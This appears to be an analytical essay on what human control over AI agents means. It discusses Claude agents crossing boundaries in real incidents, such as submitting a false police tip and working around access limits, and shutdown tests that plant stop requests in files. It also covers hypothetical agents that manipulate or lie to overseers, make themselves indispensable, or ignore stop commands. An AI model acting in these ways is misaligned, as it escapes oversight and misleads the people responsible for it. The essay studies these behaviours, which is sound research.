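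Most evaluations seem to have this problem. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026, and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failing. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate ending, and only 20 of those also recorded out-of-scope effects or broken specifications. The figure of 79 needs some caution because Bouke counted evaluations that never mentioned the distinction as not making it, and when a second reader checked a sample on questions of this kind, the two agreed only about three-quarters of the time. The 79 excludes unclear cases, and counting all of them as not making the distinction would raise it to 90.

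The same audit covered 22 incidents. In 20 of them, the environment let an out-of-scope action take effect, and 19 involved an open internet connection from a system that was supposed to be isolated. In 13, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help. In one of the other cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the abort command failed because it was misconfigured. The model then tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this run and three others in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but another misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. By the Tencent definition, this run was a loss of control even though the agent was trying to stop.

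### Little harm and a crossed boundary

Agents can also cross boundaries without doing much damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or a fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It had an incentive to reach that judgement, but the details of the best-known case support it.

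In that case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description, although the site gave no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. California's law, which requires a death or an injury, would not cover the incident, and an overseer counting harms would find almost none.

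Whether the tip crossed a boundary depends on how the instructions are read. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The tip was within bounds if the agent may do anything the instructions don't forbid, unless a false lead in a murder case counts as destructive. It was clearly out of bounds if the agent may do only what the operator had in mind, since nobody at Anthropic wanted an invented witness. The Tencent researchers avoided this difficulty by writing a complete policy for every simulated workplace, so that $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}$ was always well defined, whereas real operators write a few lines and rely on the agent to fill in the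 rest sensibly.

Other cases in the report are clearer. In one, according to Fortune, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. In another, an agent used link shorteners to get around a limit on its own tool. In the case of the data behind a fee, however, the website's owner set the limit. An operator who told an agent to get past a paywall by any means would keep control of it, in the Tencent sense, while it broke in. That seems right as an account of the operator's control, but it means a company can have perfect control of an agent that ignores everyone else's rules.

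Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In Bouke's model, this means the hazard of a safe stop was too low. Anthropic lowered $b$ by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which should lower $a$.

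The Tencent definition puts the false tip in the same class as much worse events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A temporary file left in the wrong folder would also meet the definition. Since the definition has no scale, ranking these cases requires another measure, most obviously harm.

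### Whether a stop withdraws permission

An agent can exceed its permissions while every way of stopping it still works. Suppose the agent in the record job writes one line to the billing database at record 390 without permission, then halts as soon as the overseer sends the stop. By the Tencent definition, the operator lost control at record 390, even though the overseer could have stopped the agent at any time. The 62% experiment probably contains many such runs. The same models followed the rules in all 250 runs where the rules stayed in view, so an overseer who noticed that a rule was no longer in view and repeated it halfway through would probably have prevented most of the violations.

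A defender of the permission account could answer that nobody did notice, and that control doesn't protect anything if nobody exercises it in time. This is a fair point about the single effect at record 390. But the account gives the same name to an agent that needs a reminder and an agent that nobody can stop, even though they need different fixes. The first needs a better summary, while the second needs something like the program in Munirathinam's experiment, which cut agents off whether or not they obeyed the halt.

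If control means keeping an agent within what its operator has authorised, a company could reduce its rate of lost control to zero by authorising everything. Its agents would behave as before, and its overseers would be no better able to stop them. A low rate therefore means little unless one also checks how broad the permissions are, just as a low rate of harm means little if the agent is given only harmless jobs.

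Run 2 raises the opposite problem. Suppose the agent's written permissions let it read and overwrite any record in the customer table. Every write from record 401 to record 1,000 was then permitted, so a check against those permissions alone would find no violation, even though the agent ignored the stop.

A natural reply is that a stop withdraws permission. The formal definition allows this, because $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ depends on the state, which now includes the fact that the overseer has sent a stop. From then on the agent may halt, and perhaps finish the record it is halfway through, but it may not start another. Processing record 401 is therefore an unauthorised action with a real effect that nothing interrupts. By the same reasoning, run 3 is a loss of control for only 300 records.

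*The Missing Boundary* applies this idea in one of its categories, publication after a stop signal. In the task, an agent prepared a software release. Its instructions were not to publish without confirmation and, if the operator stopped the task, to cancel all work before reporting back. After a summary omitted these instructions, one agent reported that publication was on hold, then published the release on its next turn. The release task ended in loss of control in 22.5% of its 200 runs, the second-highest rate among the first six workplaces. The operator in this task had defined in advance what a stop would mean. Most operators don't, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that an agent may therefore continue after being told to stop.

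The reply works for run 2, and it also gives a sensible result when a program blocks an agent that tries to continue. The attempt has no effect, so the operator keeps control even though the agent disobeyed. But the account now depends on the overseer's commands as well as what the operator wrote down, and it is still based only on what the agent did. In run 4, the agent was going to halt at record 400 anyway, so it wrote nothing after the stop and broke no rule. We can't determine from its permissions whether it obeys stops, because that depends on what it would have done if it had had work left when the stop arrived.

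## Control as the effect of human interventions on what happens next

The causal account defines control using the question that run 4 left unanswered. An overseer controls a variable at a given time to the extent that changing the command would change later states in the direction commanded.

Whether an overseer has control depends on the variable and the time. At record 200 of run 1, the overseer controlled both what happened to record 212 and how many more records the agent overwrote. At record 400, they controlled only how many more it overwrote. So it makes little sense to ask whether the overseer controlled run 1 as a whole.

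Chin and colleagues doubt that control is mainly influence over other things. They point out that a political party or a schoolteacher can be in control without being able to intervene physically. The causal account allows for this, because an intervention doesn't have to be physical. If pupils sit down when the teacher tells them to and would otherwise have stayed standing, the teacher controls whether they sit.

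### Four agents and two commands

Suppose the overseer of the record job can send either "stop" or "continue" at record 400. The table compares four simple agents.

| Agent | $P(\text{halt} \mid do(\text{stop}))$ | $P(\text{halt} \mid do(\text{stop})) - P(\text{halt} \mid do(\text{continue}))$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Ignores commands and never halts | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
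| Does the opposite | 0 | −1 | 1 bit |
| Always halts | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The first column of numbers is obedience, which Carey and Everitt require to be 1. The difference in the next column is the average state effect of sending "stop" instead of "continue", if the only thing that counts is whether the agent halts. The last column gives the mutual information between the command and the halt. If $C$ is the command, $Z$ is whether the agent halts, and both commands are equally likely, it is

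$$I(C; Z) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c} \sum_{z} P(z \mid do(c)) \, \log_2 \frac{P(z \mid do(c))}{P(z)}$$

The obedient agent halts half the time, and the command fully determines whether it halts, so the result is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit.

Obedience alone can't distinguish the agent that obeys from the one that always halts. Both score perfectly when tested with stop commands, even though the second never finishes a job and halts regardless of what the overseer does. Mutual information is flawed in a different way, because it gives a perfect score to the agent that does the opposite of what it is told. An overseer who knew about the reversal could steer that agent by asking for the reverse of what they wanted, but one who didn't know could tell it to stop in an emergency and it would keep going.

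The signed difference gives only the obedient agent a 1, but it loses information about less extreme agents. Suppose one agent halts after every "stop" command and also after 40% of "continue" commands, while another halts after 60% of "stop" commands and never after "continue". Both have a difference of 0.6, but the first is much safer and the second is more likely to finish its task. It is therefore better to report the two probabilities separately.

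Researchers have built something close to the always-halting agent. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained a program to play a simple war game under orders from a second program, not a person. Each of the 16 possible orders had its own test of success, with a target rate of 80%. By the end of training, every order had a success rate between 75% and 100%.

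The researchers then froze the playing program, let it reach a mid-game position, and gave it either the standard orders or the same orders with one changed. After an order to build heavy units, every new military unit was heavy, compared with none under the standard orders. But an order to attack had no detectable effect on where the army went. The army's average position, on a scale from 0 (its own base) to 1 (the enemy's base), was 0.463 after an order to attack and 0.469 after an order to defend.

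The order to attack had nevertheless met its success criterion 79% of the time in training, partly because the commander could issue it only once an army existed, when the criterion was usually easy to meet. In test positions with six units, the army met the criterion every time, but it advanced just as far under every other order of that type. It took a paired comparison to show that the order changed nothing, because the success rate, like the first column of the table, does not measure an order's effect.

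The same experiment also shows that people can have control and still get a bad result. Against one opponent, ordering heavy units instead of light ones changed the army exactly as intended, but it turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses.

### Where the influence measure comes from

Using mutual information in this way borrows from robotics. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots to learn faster by concentrating on the moments when they could affect something. A robotic arm can move an object on a table only when it can make contact with it, so its influence depends on the situation. For an action $A$, a situation $s$ and the next state $S'_j$ of object $j$, they measure influence as

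$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[ D_{KL}\left( P_{S'_j \mid s, a} \,\|\, P_{S'_j \mid s} \right) \right]$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much learning the action changes the prediction of what the object will do next. The formula averages this change over the possible actions.

Seitzer and colleagues treat all actions as equally likely. They prove that if the object's next state depends on the action under any way of choosing actions, it also does so under every way that gives each action some chance. Whether there is any influence at all therefore doesn't depend on how often the robot picks each action, but the number of bits does. If an overseer sends a stop in only 1% of runs, a perfectly obedient agent scores 0.08 bits instead of 1. Treating the commands as equally likely prevents an overseer from seeming powerless just because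 they rarely need to step in. (Choosing the probabilities that maximise the score would give the overseer's empowerment.)

Seitzer and colleagues studied a robot's influence on objects, and extending their measure to a human overseer's influence on an agent introduces two differences. First, a push contains no instruction for a box to disobey, but an agent can do the opposite of what it is told, so the table also needs the signed difference. Second, an agent can influence which command the overseer sends. The measure can't detect this because it is calculated with commands chosen at random, regardless of what the overseer believes, so an agent that had persuaded its overseer never to stop it could still score a full bit.

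The measure also describes what an overseer could change, not what any particular command did change. Seitzer and colleagues give the example of an arm that is close to an object but moves away from it. The arm still has influence over the object, because a different movement would have touched it. In *Did I Do That?* (2021), Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente object that such a test counts nearly everything near an agent as controllable at every moment. They would compare what happened with what normally happens, which they estimate by averaging over the available actions. They also warn against using "do nothing" as the baseline, since an agent that does nothing next to a bomb gets hurt.

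Their objection matters for assigning blame, but the broad test seems right for deciding whether an overseer has control. Someone who silently watches an agent that would obey a stop command has as much control over whether it halts as someone who sends the command.

### Whose commands the agent obeys

The four-agent table is based on the assumption that the overseer sends the commands. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this is in doubt. They inserted shutdown requests at ten points in recorded agent sessions and asked seven models to respond, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a request's signature to confirm that it came from a trusted operator. The average non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate was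 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

Without signatures, the same model failed to comply with 47.5% of requests on the command-line tasks, compared with 23.0% for Fable 5 and 4.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's low rate makes it look easier to control than it is, because it also obeyed shutdown requests that it should have ignored. The researchers planted these requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

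A very obedient agent can still leave its overseer with less control than its compliance suggests, because anyone who can get text into a file can also halt it. Being able to verify requests removes much of this trade-off, but not all of it. With signatures, Fable 5's non-compliance on the command-line tasks fell to zero, but in the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

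### Carey and Everitt's shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt build a fuller definition of control around a single shutdown command. Their model is a causal chain:

$$D_1 \rightarrow H \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow S \rightarrow U$$

- $D_1$ is what the AI does before the human decides whether to request a shutdown, such as how it steers a conversation.
- $H$ is the human's request, with $H = 0$ for "shut down".
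- $D_2$ is how the AI responds.
- $S$ is whether the system really shuts down, including any other agents it has created, with $S = 0$ for yes.
- $U$ is how good the result is for the human, where 0 is neutral.

Separating $D_2$ from $S$ allows for an agent that tries to shut down but can't, perhaps because it has already set up helpers that keep working. It also allows for a human who cuts the power, so that the agent's response makes no difference. Carey and Everitt call the AI's behaviour *beneficial* if the expected value of $U$ is at least 0.

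Obedience concerns only the link from $H$ to $S$, and it is no use if the human never asks for a shutdown. Carey and Everitt therefore add *vigilance*. Let $o$ be everything the human can observe, and let $U_{S=0}$ be the value of $U$ if the system shuts down. The human is vigilant if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid o] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid o] \;\Rightarrow\; H = 0$$

A vigilant human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they can see, shutting down would be better for them on average than letting the AI continue. They may also request one when it isn't needed. Someone who knows very little can be vigilant by always requesting a shutdown, and knowing more about what the AI will do lets them be vigilant with fewer requests.

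An agent could get around both conditions by making itself indispensable. Suppose the agent in the record job takes the company's shop offline when it starts and restores it only at the end. It would halt if told to, but halting it midway would leave the shop closed, so a sensible overseer lets it continue. Carey and Everitt rule this out by requiring *caution*, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$, meaning that shutting the agent down does not leave the human worse off than neutral on average.

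An agent that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious is *shutdown instructable*. Carey and Everitt prove that every such agent is beneficial, and the idea behind the proof is simple. Whenever the human can see that a shutdown would be better, they ask for one and get it. In all other situations, letting the agent proceed is at least as good as shutting it down. Averaging over everything the human might observe gives

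$$\mathbb{E}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

This guarantee is about averages, so run 1 does not contradict it. If the overseer had no sign of trouble at record 211, letting the agent continue could have been the right decision given what they knew. The customer would still have lost their data, even though the agent obeyed and the overseer was watching closely.

As the four-agent table shows, the definition also counts an agent that always shuts down as shutdown instructable, as long as shutting down is harmless. The agent is obedient, and the human can't fail to be vigilant, because the agent shuts down whatever the human decides. But the overseer can't get it to do any work. This gap doesn't matter for Carey and Everitt's purpose, which was to guarantee that people can stop an AI. A definition of control over whether the agent works would also have to cover how the agent responds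 to "continue".

### A chatbot that reverses every command

An AI can also do what the human wants without obeying them. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it always shuts down when that would be better for the human, whatever the human asked for. Their main example is a chatbot that can manipulate its user before the user decides whether to end the conversation. One version manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they asked.

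Suppose a conversation is worth 1 to a user who wants it and −1 to a user who doesn't, shutting down is worth 0, and half of all users want to talk.

| The user wants to | After manipulation, the user asks the bot to | The bot | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Shut down | Keeps talking | 1 |
| Stop | Keep talking | Shuts down | 0 |

The average is 1/2, the same as an honest and obedient chatbot would achieve. Every user gets what they wanted, so someone who judged control by results would find nothing wrong. But this bot, the agent in the third row of the four-agent table, would keep talking if a user's friend typed "shut down". Its obedience is 0, so it is shutdown aligned but not shutdown instructable.

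Carey and Everitt prove a theorem that gives some support to the hope that such cases are rare. It applies to a cautious agent that doesn't always shut down and whose own decision determines whether it does. The theorem also assumes that whenever the human asks for a shutdown, or isn't vigilant, the agent can't rule out that shutting down would be best. Such an agent can be shutdown aligned only by ensuring that the human is vigilant and then following every shutdown request they would actually make.

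This theorem doesn't apply to the manipulative chatbot, because the chatbot can infer the user's real wish by correcting for how its manipulation distorts the request. A more realistic agent might learn someone's wishes from months of conversations. As agents get better at predicting what their users want, user satisfaction becomes weaker evidence that the agents would obey their users.

### What would happen if the human changed their mind

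Carey and Everitt test whether a human is in control by imagining that the human wants something else. They take the idea from Alexander Turner, who calls it *non-obstruction*. An agent is non-obstructive for a set of possible changes of mind if, after each of them, the human does at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down.

The manipulative chatbot fails this test. Suppose the user no longer cares about the conversation and just wants the bot to do as it is told. The bot keeps doing the opposite, and the average value to the user falls from 1/2 to −1, which is lower than the 0 that shutting it down would have given.

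The central theorem of *Human Control* is that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that preserves vigilance. A change of mind preserves vigilance when a human who was vigilant before it is still vigilant after it.

One direction of the proof repeats the earlier argument about averages. A change in the human's values doesn't affect how the agent responds when someone imposes a shutdown request, so an obedient agent stays obedient. The human is still vigilant by assumption, so they still get a shutdown whenever they can see it would be better, and they do at least as well as they would by always shutting the agent down.

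For the other direction, suppose an agent sometimes ignores a shutdown request, even if only in a situation that never comes up. A hypothetical human could request a shutdown in exactly that situation, and being ignored could be a disaster for them. If the disaster is bad enough, this human would have done better to shut the agent down from the start, so the agent obstructs them. Carey and Everitt use a similar construction for lapses in vigilance.

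The theorem doesn't mention caution. An agent that has made itself indispensable can be non-obstructive, because the human does badly without it too.

This result is a strong argument for defining control through commands instead of outcomes, since an agent that merely guesses well will fail some people whose wishes change. But it sets a very high standard, because a single refusal is enough to fail it. No model in the tests by Biyani and colleagues complied in every scenario, so all seven would obstruct someone. The standard can't distinguish a model that refuses 0.1% of requests from one that refuses half of them. The probabilities in the four-agent table are more useful for comparing real agents.

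### Commands that the agent engineered

Suppose that at record 400 the overseer asks whether a backup exists. The agent falsely says it does, so the overseer sends "continue" instead of "stop". The agent continues, and it would have halted if told to, so it gets perfect scores in every column of the four-agent table. Yet it would be strange to say that the overseer controlled what happened next, because the agent's false answer in effect chose the command.

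The causal model shows why the scores don't detect this manipulation. In the original equations, the command depended only on $w$, a background fact about whether the overseer had seen something worrying. Now $w$ depends on the agent's message, and imposing a command with $do(C = 1)$ removes the message's effect on the command. To detect the manipulation, one has to intervene on the message instead and ask which command the overseer would have sent if it had been true.

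Carey and Everitt show that training an agent not to care about shutdown doesn't solve this problem. In *utility indifference*, an agent receives a compensating reward when humans ask it to shut down, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid the request. They construct a case where such an agent earns extra reward by manipulating the operator, so it does, and then obeys whatever request results. The agent is obedient but fails to ensure vigilance, because some operators who want a shutdown no longer ask for one. The average value to the operator is −1/4, which is worse than shutting the agent down.

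Vigilance rules out threats and lies that keep people from requesting a shutdown they need. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it doesn't rule out all manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and if the cure is valuable enough, a vigilant human has no reason to shut the agent down. Agents might even manipulate people into being vigilant. In earlier work, Nate Soares and colleagues prohibited *attempts* to manipulate, which covers more of these cases. Carey and Everitt chose a definition based on behaviour partly because researchers can test it without access to an agent's internals.

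Banning all influence on the overseer would be simpler, but it would rule out useful warnings. If the agent had warned the overseer at record 211 that the next record was an only copy, it would have influenced the command and given the overseer more control. Researchers disagree about how much influence to allow. Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires that agents neither prevent nor cause the pressing of a shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage such a request. That seems right when the agent encourages it by telling the truth. But an agent that frightened its overseer into a needless shutdown would be manipulating them just as much as one that falsely reassured them.

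Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, distinguishes trust from capture by how an agent affects its overseers' judgement. On what Clark calls the trust route, the agent can make them less inclined to intervene by giving them better information. In capture, it does so by degrading their information, their options or their ability to coordinate. Interventions become less frequent in both cases, so an overseer who hasn't intervened for a year may have a trustworthy agent or an override that doesn't work in practice.

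Clark also argues that good intentions are a weak defence against capture. An AI that aims at everyone's welfare has some reason not to manipulate its overseers, because their welfare counts too. But Clark assumes there are only 20,000 overseers among 8.1 billion people, or about 2.5 in a million. Given the argument's other assumptions, concern for the overseers' welfare deters the AI only from manipulation that would achieve less than roughly that fraction of its whole goal. The argument applies to an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An AI that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a much better reason to keep them well informed.

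Control can also slip away without a lie or a disobeyed command. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. In round $t$, the person follows the advice with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)(1 - \varepsilon_t)$$

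where $\eta(m_t)$ is how much the message $m_t$ builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If every message has an $\eta$ of 0.1 and nothing fades, someone who starts out fully independent is following the advice 65% of the time after ten rounds and 88% after twenty. Oberman's everyday example is a driver who stops checking the directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

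A message can make a person more reliant on an adviser even when it recommends exactly what they were already going to do, so checking each message for its effect on behaviour would find nothing wrong. Whether the adviser benefits from building reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Resetting the adviser's influence often enough removes the incentive, whereas a single check at deployment can miss it.

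### How much of the definition depends on outcomes

Two of the three conditions in Carey and Everitt's account of control contain $U$, the human's utility, even though the account is supposed to explain control without reducing it to good results. Only the obedience condition doesn't depend on judgements about outcomes. Suppose two companies run the record job with identical agents, and both overseers ignore the same warning. One company cares mostly about speed and has backups of everything, while the other must not lose a single record. The first overseer may count as vigilant when the second doesn't. In that case, only the first agent could be shutdown instructable, even though both agents respond identically to every command.

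Carey and Everitt accept that vigilance and caution are value-laden. They also acknowledge that this is awkward for anyone trying to build such an agent, because someone who fully knew $U$ could build an AI that maximises it, making instructions largely unnecessary. They reply that the definitions set a target which people can approach without knowing $U$. To help with vigilance, other AIs could debate a plan in front of the overseer, or researchers could use interpretability tools to detect lies. Penalties for large or irreversible effects would help with caution.

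This is a reasonable reply about engineering, but the definition itself still depends on outcomes. Obedience also has a difficulty, because someone has to say what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt mention an AI that runs an electricity network and could be dangerous to switch off abruptly.

Later work has mostly separated the conditions. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that assuming access to the human's utility limits practical use, and proposes an agent with five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The first four don't refer to what the human wants from the task. Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept correction without benefiting the human, or the reverse. He has to assume vigilance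 and caution again to show that the five objectives benefit the human on average.

The truthfulness objective is weaker than vigilance, though it is an attractive substitute because it requires only facts. Nayebi's agent gets the maximum score if everything it says is true, so it also gets that score if it says nothing. An agent that never mentions that record 212 is the only copy would still get the maximum score.

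Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, concentrates on obedience. The method lets the agent refuse shutdowns and other changes to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to prevent them by other means. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In one example, an agent can walk straight to its target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or make a detour to a button that disables such requests. The agent walks straight ahead and shuts down if asked, because the detour gains it nothing and accepting earns the bonus. Hudson leaves vigilance and caution to the agent's original goal.

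Thorstad also makes obedience depend on outcomes, but in the opposite direction. The main version of the problem requires agents to shut down on request only when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. It is meant to test arguments about existential risk, and demanding obedience everywhere can make agents worse at their work. It would be too narrow as a definition of control, because the agent in run 2 could ignore every request to stop and still satisfy it.

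Oberman shows that at least some claims about lost control don't depend on knowing the human's utility function. Oberman considers every utility function and asks how much value a person could guarantee under each, whatever the adviser said. None of these guarantees can rise as the person relies more on the adviser, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person might do and the person doesn't use the advice when deciding for themselves. If every guarantee falls or stays the same, we can conclude that the person has not gained control without knowing what they want. But many changes raise some guarantees and lower others, which makes the comparison inconclusive.

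We can apply a simpler test, which also avoids utility, to the misled overseer of the record job. We ask which command the overseer would have sent if they had known the relevant facts, and whether the agent kept those facts from them. The overseer who heard about a backup that didn't exist would have sent a stop if they had known the truth, so "continue" was not really their decision, whether or not stopping would have turned out well. The weak point of this test is the word "relevant". A complete and accurate report on all 1,000 records would have included the fact that record 212 was an only copy, but the overseer could not have read the report in time.

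## Control as what makes a person answerable

If an overseer cannot read a report on 1,000 records in time, they may not know when to send a stop command, even if the command works perfectly. On the fourth account of control, this overseer lacks control because they are in no position to answer for what the agent does.

The account grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" over lethal force without agreeing on what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough. That person may be able to influence only the parts of the process that matter least morally, or may only press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a large difference may be unable to respond sensibly in the situation,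 or may misjudge what the system can do. Criminal courts usually look for knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well as a causal link. If a state simply names an officer as responsible, a charge against that officer may therefore be unfair and also fail in court.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from *guidance control*, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in 1998 to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, of a type that Harry Frankfurt introduced, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. The instructor would have forced the car to the right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. The learner could not have made the car go left, but they still guided it to the right and are responsible for that. On this view,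 responsibility depends on how the learner came to turn. The process behind the action has to respond to reasons, so that the learner would have tried something else if, say, a child had been in the road. It also has to be the learner's own and not, for example, the work of a hypnotist.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these two requirements to actions that people carry out through machines. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) work out both conditions for AI agents. A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change the system's behavior. The person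 to whom the outcome is traced must understand what the system can do and be suitably placed to take moral responsibility for it.

The agent in run 1 of the record job fails the tracking condition, even though it halts as soon as the overseer sends a stop. The company had a strong reason to keep record 212, since no other copy existed, but the agent would have overwritten it with or without that reason. On the causal account, the overseer controlled what happened to record 212 until the agent reached it, but under the tracking condition the job was never under proper control, because the agent could not tell which records mattered.

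It also matters which reasons the agent tracks. Baum and colleagues borrow a distinction between *proximal* reasons, which bear on a single action, and *distal* reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. A self-driving car can brake and merge exactly as its driver wants and still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good local reason for declining each meeting, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would never have approved this pattern, and nobody would find it by checking the refusals one at a time. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should write down their distal reasons before the agent starts, along with when it must hand a decision back, and revise them after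 inspecting what it did.

Run 2 is a problem for tracking. Suppose the overseer's worry at record 400 was a false alarm, and the agent ignored the stop and got every record right, as the company wanted. The agent failed to track the overseer's proximal reason for stopping, but it served the company's distal reasons better than an obedient agent would have. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, makes this problem harder by arguing that the reasons that count are good reasons, not whatever reasons motivate the people in charge. On this view, an agent that always acted on good reasons would track perfectly even if it disregarded everyone's orders.

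Veluwenkamp points out that if something is a reason for anyone to act, we can't tell whose control a system is under from the fact that it tracks that reason. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a particular person's role, such as a supervisor's duty to their own students. Their reply explains whose reasons the agent tracks, but it doesn't show whether that person can still change what the agent does.

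Tracing doesn't solve this problem, because the person traced need not be the overseer. An engineer who understood the record job and chose to run it without backups could satisfy the tracing condition even if they were asleep when it ran.

### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

Much of this work responds to a fear of *responsibility gaps*, cases in which a machine does harm and nobody is to blame because nobody controlled or foresaw what it did. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no such gaps. In their view, some harms are nobody's fault, and people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is that a machine may carry more risk than is morally acceptable, which they call a *control gap*. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe a control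 gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate.

This approach fits run 1 well. Blaming the overseer or the agent seems pointless, but somebody set up a job that carried too high a risk, whether or not anyone deserves blame. The drawback is that control again depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* also rejects attempts to dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem, because AI can create gaps in several forms of responsibility, not only blame.

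Baum and colleagues try to close the gap by separating blame from *answerability*, a duty to explain and justify oneself to those with standing to ask. In the record job, those people would include the customer whose data are gone. The person who answers might show that they acted rightly, or admit that something went wrong but offer a good excuse. The question of blame arises only if both replies fail. Baum and colleagues also hold that answerability is *strict*, meaning that it applies even to someone who did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the harm, provided that they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Several people can each owe a full answer for the same harm, so the company would still have to explain the missing backup fully even if the agent's developer also had something to explain.

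### What an overseer needs, and what Article 14 requires

These conditions apply to a whole system of people and machines. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* examines what the individual overseer needs in order to reduce risk. It identifies four conditions and compares them with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate.

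| Condition | What the overseer needs | Matching parts of Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Some action that really changes the system or its effects | (d) disregard, override or reverse an output; (e) bring the system to a safe halt |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it | (a) understand and monitor the system; (b) stay aware of automation bias; (c) interpret outputs correctly |
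| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through | (b), (d) and (e), in part |
| Fitting intentions | The will to do the job properly | No direct match |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking it. The match is inexact in places. For example, a stop button gives an overseer causal power, but the overseer also needs enough self-control to press it.

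The first three conditions together make an overseer morally responsible, and the fourth makes them effective. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions might override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has the power, knowledge and self-control that make them fully responsible for the results, but their oversight increases the risk it should reduce. Article 14 barely addresses such motives, although the Act's penalties give people a reason to comply.

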